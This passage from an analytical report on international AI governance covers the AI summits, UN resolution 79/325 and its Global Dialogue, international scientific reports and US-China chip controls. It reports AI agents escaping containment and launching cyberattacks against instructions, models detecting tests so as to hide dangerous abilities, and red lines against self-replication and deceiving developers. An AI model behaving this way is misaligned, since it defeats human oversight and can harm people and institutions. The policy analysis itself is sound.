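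Even so, the Seoul commitments come closer to a brokered bargain than anything else in the series, because they had a text and a deadline and some of the companies acted on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so they gave up little by signing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the weeks around the Paris summit, though some other signatories missed the deadline. A company that restrains itself alone may lose business to its rivals, so it has some reason to prefer a joint promise.

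The hosts did less well with governments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement about working towards shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. China attended but did not sign. At both summits, the organisers lost China's support when they moved from general concern to something more specific.

### Paris and New Delhi

France held the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron's government added work, culture, the environment and public-interest uses of AI to the programme. It also used the summit to attract investment in France, announcing €109 billion. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

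Accounts of the reasons differ. CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, reports that Britain and the United States thought the statement would slow innovation and did too little about security. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, adds the complaint that it lacked "operational clarity". Britain mostly objected that the text was too vague and said too little about national security, whereas the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" and warned other countries against working with China. A broker might have tried a text with less about regulation and more about security. But Donald Trump had been president for only three weeks, and his officials may not have been ready to sign anything.

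A year later in New Delhi, India's government built its summit around access to computing power, skills and the benefits of AI for poorer countries. CEPA counted 91 countries endorsing the final declaration and Nawar counted 86, perhaps because some added their names late. Both counts include the United States and China. According to CEPA, the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. It offers guiding principles, shared tools and voluntary measures, but creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

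Nawar argues that American policy was the same on both occasions, with the Trump administration accepting voluntary coordination and rejecting anything that might limit its freedom to regulate. If so, India got the United States to sign by finding wording that fitted the existing American position, which took some diplomatic skill, since France had failed to do it. India also gave developing countries more of the agenda than they had had in Britain. But the text had to contain very little for the United States to sign it.

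| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Who did not | Most specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No government that attended | Support for a joint scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Company commitments; ministerial statement | 16 companies; 27 countries and the EU | China (ministerial statement) | Companies to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit |
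| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries | United States, Britain | Broad principles only |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI impact | 86 or 91 countries | No major AI power | Voluntary principles and shared tools |

### How much the host mattered

Each host had considerable control over the agenda. Tallberg expected the chairs of negotiations to steer towards outcomes they liked, and a summit host has more room to do so than most chairs because it picks the guests and topics and answers to no permanent organisation. The three programmes closely matched the hosts' interests. Britain had Google DeepMind and a new team of government safety researchers, France wanted investment in its own AI industry, and India wanted cheaper access to the technology for countries that did not develop it.

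They explain the topics better than the loss of ambition, because governments were also changing their minds outside the summits. American voters had replaced Biden with Trump. Britain, no longer a host, refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris and within days renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If Sunak's successors had hosted in 2025 with the 2023 programme, they would have faced the same American delegation.

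A British host might still have followed up on the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul to bring to Paris. The French organisers could have set another date for governments or outside experts to compare them. In 1985, supporters of an ozone treaty failed to get controls but did get a target date for negotiating them. After Paris, another AI summit was scheduled, but there was no date for an agreement.

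### The Hiroshima process and Évian

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had started its own work on AI before the Bletchley Park summit. Japan chaired the group in 2023 and launched what became the Hiroshima process. On 30 October 2023 the members published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The EU was then finishing a binding law, its AI Act, while the United States and Japan preferred voluntary measures. Because the code was voluntary, the EU could keep its law and the others did not have to write one.

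Japan therefore brokered a text that governments with different policies could accept without changing those policies. The code has lasted better than most summit declarations because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a permanent body with its own staff, runs a system for companies to report how they follow it. Ministers and officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026.

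The G7 leaders paid the process less attention. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the texts from their summit in Évian, France, that June did not mention it. Macron had invited the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders, and had brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. The leaders talked mainly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents.

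They did agree on protecting children. Their declaration calls for AI systems suited to the user's age and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This is more substantive than most of the New Delhi text. But no G7 government had opposed protecting children from AI, so the French hosts had little disagreement to overcome. Their success is therefore little evidence of what a host could do on a subject that divides these governments.

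### Who negotiated resolution 79/325

Most countries had no part in the G7's work. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major initiatives on AI governance, while seven developed countries belonged to all of them. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, governments promised in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to every country, but they left the details for later.

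Two ambassadors to the UN, Maritza Chan of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez of Spain, led the negotiations on those details. They circulated an outline in February 2025 and then a series of drafts. The hardest question was whether the dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. Under a UN draft from June 2025, governments would have begun consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be ready before their 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an account by a civil-society project that followed the talks, calls this contentious.

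The July draft replaced the resolution with a "declaration reflecting common understandings" on priority areas. The final version dropped the declaration too. It instead requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings", which will feed into the 2027 review. This left open the possibility of a negotiated text for governments that wanted one, while committing the others only to talks. The General Assembly adopted this version as a resolution on 26 August 2025, without a vote.

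This is the clearest case of brokerage in AI talks between governments. Chan and Gómez faced opposed positions, changed their text twice in response, and ended with one that no government blocked. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, describes months of difficult negotiations. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, credits the two ambassadors' leadership with the consensus, but this is weak evidence because the ministry is praising its own ambassador. Stronger evidence would show which delegations gave way and what their instructions were. Governments had also committed to both bodies a year earlier and would have been embarrassed to fail, so the pressure to agree did not come only from the brokers.

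The bargain settled who would meet, how often and about what, but set no rules for how anyone should develop or use AI. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also excludes military AI. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event. The UN Secretariat has to support it from existing resources, with voluntary contributions to help delegates from developing countries travel.

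The resolution schedules only two sessions of the Dialogue, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, after which the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it. Members of the scientific panel, by contrast, serve three-year terms. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July 2026 meeting noticed this difference. A delegation that dislikes where the Dialogue is heading can wait for the mandate to run out instead of blocking it.

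### The first Global Dialogue

The President of the General Assembly appointed two more ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to chair the first session. They spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over half of these came from Asia and Africa.

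ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in their submissions. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first.

A trade of the kind Koh arranged, with each side giving way on what it values less, would be difficult here, even though the situation at first seems to suit one. The groups that care most about safety have no votes in the UN and cannot offer anything as states. Governments are instead divided over AI capacity, which many want and a few countries and companies mostly hold. A deal on capacity would need something from those few, above all the United States, whose government was keeping its distance.

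Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta are not literally right to describe the United States as absent, but an adviser at that level could hardly have agreed to anything new.

National statements also diverged on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis of the session by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, found explicit references to human rights law in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China. Access to AI was the one recurring theme, and *Dialogue as Governance* suggested that it was also where the Dialogue might produce commitments.

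López had said beforehand that the process should lead to tangible outcomes, and Tammsaar had hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", after the conference that adopted the UN Charter in 1945. What followed was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, released on 8 September. They described four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

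- AI could greatly help development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps remain between countries in computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of a system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would publicly deny any of these points, and none had to approve the summary. The third point is also hard to reconcile with the national statements, unless convergence means only that nobody objected. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes.

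López and Tammsaar were therefore good conveners. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, thanked them for almost a year of work behind the scenes. Keeping every government in the process must have been hard. But they had no authority to negotiate a text, so we cannot tell from the session whether they could have brokered one.

### What the brokers had to work with

A broker's platform is the time, staff, powers and standing that come with the job. Mostafa Tolba had run the UN Environment Programme for eleven years when he drafted the ozone compromise of 1987. Nobody who has tried to bring governments together on AI has had a comparable platform.

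| Broker | Time in the role | Useful powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit host | About a year | Sets the agenda, chooses the guests, drafts the text | The next host can drop the work |
| Chan and Gómez, for resolution 79/325 | Nine months | Wrote successive drafts | Any of 193 governments could object |
| Co-chairs of the Global Dialogue | One session | Choose the topics, write the summary | No budget and little time |
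| UN Secretary-General | Five years, renewable | Public attention, a permanent staff | Depends on the permanent members of the Security Council for reappointment |

A host government has money, officials and a head of government who can call other leaders. But it also has its own interests, and each new host starts with a new team. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned just before the Paris summit that the series relied heavily on hosts' ability to organise quickly and obtain commitments, and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the early ones. It recommended a small permanent secretariat and a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together.

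The co-chairs of the Dialogue have a better claim to neutrality because they come from small states with no leading AI company to protect. But they are ambassadors who do this work without extra pay while also running their countries' missions in New York. Several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, jointly provide their secretariat. The co-chairs also leave after one session, just when delegations have got to know them. Koh worked on the law of the sea for years, long enough to learn what each delegation would really accept.

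UN Secretary-General António Guterres made AI one of his main subjects. In Geneva he proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres use renewable energy by 2030, but he had nothing to offer governments in exchange. His second term ends on 31 December 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical and his departure badly timed for AI governance.

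A departing Secretary-General can still start a diplomatic initiative, as Javier Pérez de Cuéllar did when he opened consultations on seabed mining less than two years before he left office. But he was trying to rescue an existing treaty, while the next Secretary-General will inherit a meeting and a panel on AI but no draft treaty.

ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched a commission on AI in July 2026 with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Its members include several heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission could matter because companies control much of what governments would have to bargain over. But so far it has concentrated on the 2.2 billion people without internet access, and it has no mandate to negotiate rules for frontier AI.

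Better platforms would not remove the underlying disagreement. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the American government sees no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors examining the inner workings of its models. If that is right, the contract zone for a strict agreement is empty and no chair could broker one. Narrower deals may still be possible, but powerful states may not need a broker to reach them, which is what Moravcsik would expect.

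On 23 September 2026, for example, France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting on the risks of increasingly capable AI. The American and Chinese representatives took opposite positions (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days later the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, which they had agreed at a summit between their leaders in Washington rather than at the Council meeting (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

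### Useful habits or display

Velasco and colleagues make the best case for the summits. They argue that meeting regularly gave governments and companies deadlines, that Bletchley Park led Britain and the United States to create AI safety institutes, and that attention from heads of government strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. They also note that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. Some of these authors had reason to think well of the summits, since Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI and Yoshua Bengio led the scientific report that the first summit commissioned.

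The strongest evidence of the summits' influence is that companies that had not published safety frameworks did so when given a deadline between Seoul and Paris. The practice has continued even though the summits have moved on to other subjects. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish similar frameworks, so a voluntary promise has become a legal duty there, which is a more substantial result than the summit declarations alone would suggest. The Seoul summit did not invent the practice, but it probably helped make it normal.

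Csernatoni took the opposite view in October 2024, calling the summits "pageantry" that could hide the lack of enforceable rules. The later Paris and New Delhi summits support this view for agreements among governments. Endorsements rose from 28 countries to about 90, while the content shrank. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI in 2024. Csernatoni thought that treaty was also weak, because it has no robust way of checking compliance.

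Aneja and Gupta make a similar complaint about the Geneva session. They argue that researchers and civil society have already documented the harms many times, and that the UN has no authority to turn another discussion into commitments. They are right, but they expect more of a first meeting than governments had authorised. Most of the countries that took part had never had a formal role in talks on AI governance. If they are eventually to accept rules, they will need officials who know the subject and one another, and a yearly meeting helps with both. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue.

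Whether the dialogue becomes more than a meeting depends on its next chairs. On 16 October 2026 Baerbock's successor appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, whose country co-hosted the Seoul summit, to run the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Unlike López and Tammsaar, they also have to get governments to agree on the "common understandings" that Chan and Gómez left in the resolution in place of a declaration. They have until the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

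## International scientific reports on AI: leadership by ideas

By the second session of the Dialogue in May 2027, governments should have a new report from the UN's scientific panel on AI. Another group of scientists has been writing similar reports since the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, chairs the older group and co-chairs the UN panel. Both groups review published research, as the IPCC does for climate change, but neither needs governments to approve its wording. If they are intellectual leaders, their reports should have led someone to change a law, a diplomatic text or a negotiating position.

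### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific report on frontier AI. DSIT, the British technology department, published an interim version in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and a full report in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

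More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments, and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

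Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. China took part but the United States did not, although many of the writers work at American universities. The advisers could comment on technical points but could not veto any of the text.

The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. It sorted these into malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, including a loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as lost jobs. It found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It had also become more common for models to distinguish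 tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release.

The report left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and how far material obstacles would still stop someone who had good instructions for making a weapon. According to the report, the systems of the time were not yet capable enough to escape human control, but were improving in the relevant skills.

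That judgement rested on evidence from before December 2025 and was soon out of date. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, described AI agents that had recently escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks in violation of their instructions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and they began publishing shorter updates between editions.

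Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove, while those that wait for proof may be harmed before they get it. The UN panel took up the term five months later.

### The UN panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members from the Secretary-General's shortlist. They come from every region, with two each from the United States and China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the IPCC's cycles last six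 or seven years, which leaves outsiders far more time to review drafts.

The panel's remit includes farming, schools, health, jobs, human rights and child safety. Much of its report concerns who controls the technology. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some had not followed them.

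The panel also listed large gaps in knowledge. In one forecast, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in another, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% in relative terms, but Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel counted more than 40 kinds of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence about how well any of them work.

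| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, one chair | 40 members, two co-chairs |
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |
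| Latest edition | February 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) |

### From the reports into law and diplomacy

The most specific claims of influence come from a July 2026 discussion among experts, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers. It covered California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, which requires companies to report serious incidents in four categories. According to the summary, these provisions draw on both the Safety Report and a study commissioned by the state. The influence of the two sources is hard to separate because Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer worked on the California study and also belong to the Safety Report's writing group. The same ideas could therefore have reached the legislature without any international report.

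The participants also noted that the Safety Report's three categories of risk, misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, appear in Chinese AI law. If Chinese officials took the categories from the report, scientists with no power over China have affected how its government classifies AI risks. But the categories are fairly obvious, and a summary of anonymous remarks cannot establish where they came from. A citation or a drafting note would be much better evidence.

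The report had less effect on the AI summits, although governments had created it for them. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, and a British minister wrote in another foreword that India would showcase the report at the summit in New Delhi. But the summit's declaration did not mention risk or safety. The hosts wanted American support, which gave them a reason to leave these out regardless of what the scientists had found.

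António Guterres has made more use of the UN panel. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said when the panel launched its report, according to UN News (2026). On 23 November he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about incidents and near misses. These requests closely match gaps that the panel had described in July. But Guterres had wanted international rules for AI long before the panel existed, so the panel gave him evidence for a position he already held.

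Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. More than a billion people started using AI between those years, and governments would have noticed that growth even without scientists' help.

Nobody has yet shown that either report changed a government's position on an AI agreement. By contrast, the diplomat who chaired the climate talks credited the IPCC's first report with making the 1992 treaty possible. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN panel, which published its first report only five months ago and has no treaty talks to inform.

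### Chinese and Western scientists on red lines

Some of the same scientists have tried to agree among themselves on limits for AI. In October 2023 Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its developers.

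Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds, which resemble red lines. But Anthropic and OpenAI had been writing such thresholds since 2023, so the meeting was at most one influence among several.

The scientists have been more successful at staying in touch. Soviet and American physicists had no such contact in 1946, but Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the Safety Report, as are Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning.

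Ressa took the idea of red lines to the General Assembly in September 2025, when she announced a public call, signed by more than 200 prominent people, for governments to agree on red lines and on ways to enforce them by the end of 2026. Governments will miss that date. In late November Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Participants in Bridgetown did urge support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They may have had Ressa's call in mind, but the recent incidents with AI agents would explain their demand equally well.

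### How far the experts agree

Peter Haas, who studied the ozone scientists, expected the members of an epistemic community to share values and a policy aim as well as an understanding of the problem. AI researchers do not yet agree to that extent. Contributors to the Safety Report include Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will probably take decades to spread. They could contribute to the same report because nobody had to endorse all of it.

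Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is enough concern to justify a government's attention, but not a consensus, and opinions may have changed since.

The experts agree more on the narrower point that current tests cannot establish that a powerful system is safe. Both reports support this, but they are not independent. Bengio leads both projects, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir worked on both, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. A government that distrusts one report therefore has little reason to treat the other as confirmation.

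### Whether the UN panel is independent

A week after the panel published its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel had named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. But it had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions, and it had not published its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents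 of the panel.

Their request for disclosure is reasonable, because some members, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, have worked for companies that sell AI. Excluding them would deprive the panel of much of its knowledge of how companies build and test their systems. Publishing their interests would have very little downside.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the panel handled disagreement. Its mandate is to document disputes as well as consensus, but the members offered a "broad consensus" and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They described disputes in economics, but mostly ones between published studies. Readers cannot tell which points divided the members themselves, or how deeply. This is a more serious problem than the missing details about donors, because a negotiator needs to know which findings are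 likely to hold up when another delegation challenges them.

Tucker and colleagues asked why the panel gave so much room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and so little to the harms of existing systems. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objected that the panel's framing hides the people who make decisions about AI. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, thought the panel duplicated the work of UNESCO and the ITU. The complaint about catastrophic risk seems overstated, since the panel wrote at length about sexual deepfakes, languages that AI serves badly, and chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves.

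The panel's independence from governments also makes its findings easier for delegations in New York to ignore, because no government has accepted the text. But the panel's members had full discretion over the wording, so no government could soften it the way oil-producing countries have softened the IPCC's summaries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the report and could add footnotes, which would have recorded objections without changing the scientists' text.

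### Evidence without recommendations

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel officially recommends policies. According to Tanner and colleagues, Bengio and Ressa argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. If a panel endorsed a treaty, governments that opposed the treaty would have a reason to reject the panel's science too.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not strictly followed this rule. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform is a promising place for governments and developers to talk. In a United Nations press release, Ressa called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high, which is as much a value judgement as a finding.

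Both co-chairs go further when they speak for themselves. Ressa had publicly backed red lines before she joined the panel. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio called for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, and for international agreements to guarantee safe designs. He was entitled to do so, and most people who know the subject well have opinions about it. But anyone who wants to dismiss the panel can now describe it as a project run by campaigners. His advocacy didn't win over the American representative, who warned the same meeting against global governance.

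Scientists can help negotiators compare options without choosing for them. The ozone modellers and the MIT team that studied seabed mining did this by estimating the effects of rival proposals. AI scientists have no comparable estimates of how far, for example, a licensing rule or a limit on computing power would reduce the risk of a serious accident. They may not be able to produce them yet, since the panel found out little about which instruments work. The panel plans a separate brief on that subject, which could be more useful to negotiators than another list of risks.

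### AI as a race or a means of development

Bengio describes AI as a danger that all countries share, but many governments see it as a race. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In the invented case of the two polluting states, research made controls more valuable without changing their cost. A government that believes it is in a race has a further reason to resist any limit, because it might lose its lead. Evidence of danger then has to outweigh that possible loss before an agreement looks attractive.

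Bengio answered in his speech that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it. The companies are divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September, Trump gathered top executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Although companies chose the race, one that would like to slow down may keep going if it expects its rivals to continue.

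Many poorer countries see AI mainly as a means of development, which is why governments put capacity-building first in their submissions to the Dialogue. Chinese officials appeal to this idea when they present China as a partner that will help others narrow the "intelligence gap". The idea of AI as a means of development is easier to reconcile with Bengio's concerns than the idea of a race is. The UN panel found that most countries cannot assess the most capable models, so the same training and computing power could help them both use AI and check whether it is safe.

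In Bridgetown, Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The participants asked for human control of frontier models and for shared regional pools of AI chips. Their closing text, "Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

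## American and Chinese power in AI governance

Poorer countries at the Bridgetown summit hoped to share advanced AI chips, but most of those chips are in the United States. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The estimate covers only machines known to outsiders, but a few secret data centres could hardly reverse the United States' five-to-one lead over China.

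The American advantage goes beyond the number of machines. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with Dutch equipment, but TSMC and its Dutch supplier both rely on so much American technology that the US government can forbid a sale between two foreign companies. American cloud companies also rent out computing power around the world, and American investors finance most of the leading developers.

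China has fewer chips than the United States but has other ways to reward or punish other countries. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. Its companies release capable AI models that anyone can download and run, which appeals to governments that cannot afford American services. Chinese state banks have also financed ports and telephone networks abroad for decades.

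A state with such resources is a structural leader only if it uses them to get others to accept a common rule, as American officials used access to their market in the ozone talks. If it uses them to get ahead regardless of what others sign, it is acting as a competitor. Two strong states can also bargain as equals, both accepting the same duty because each gains from it, without either paying or threatening the other.

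### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the American Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to China, and it refused most applications. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions that exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department dropped the limit on data exchange and restricted those versions too.

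The controls also cover chipmaking machines, and they apply abroad. They prohibit a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment from making restricted chips for certain Chinese customers, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said publicly in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He and his colleagues also wanted to keep the chips from the Chinese military. China could not have ended the controls by promising to test its models or report accidents, because nobody offered it that deal.

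American influence over allies is a better example of structural leadership. Japan and the Netherlands make chipmaking equipment that American companies cannot replace, and in 2023 both adopted export controls after months of American pressure. The United States had used its position in the industry to influence what two other governments accepted. But the controls they shared covered who may buy the machines and put no limits on how anyone develops or uses AI.

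The Biden administration came closest to using chips to secure wider rules in January 2025, a week before leaving office, when it issued a regulation that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else faced a cap, which companies could exceed if their data centres met American security standards. These standards were meant to stop theft and smuggling, and did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration withdrew the regulation in May 2025, before most companies had to comply.

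Trump has been more willing to sell chips to China for a price. In April 2025 his officials blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits. That summer they let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as saying that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. If he is right, the United States has less to offer or withhold than its share of the world's computing power suggests.

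China has also shown that it can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced much wider export controls on rare earths, including case-by-case review of sales for advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Neither he nor Xi Jinping had asked the other to accept any rule about AI when they met in South Korea three weeks later and agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended an expansion of its own blacklist.

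For these reasons, the controls on China look like ordinary competition. Someone who favours the structural reading could answer that a government has to build up leverage before it can use it, and that a future president could offer chips in return for safety rules. That is possible, but the offer becomes less valuable each year as Chinese companies improve their own chips.

### American objections and Pax Silica

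The Trump administration has given several reasons for opposing global rules. Its AI plan of July 2025 said that bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had backed burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI and wanted each country to keep its independence.

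These objections partly follow from American strength. Any limit on the largest models would fall mainly on American companies, and the United States has only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. Keohane's reasoning suggests that the largest actor would organise the others, but the United States has so far valued its lead in AI above common rules.

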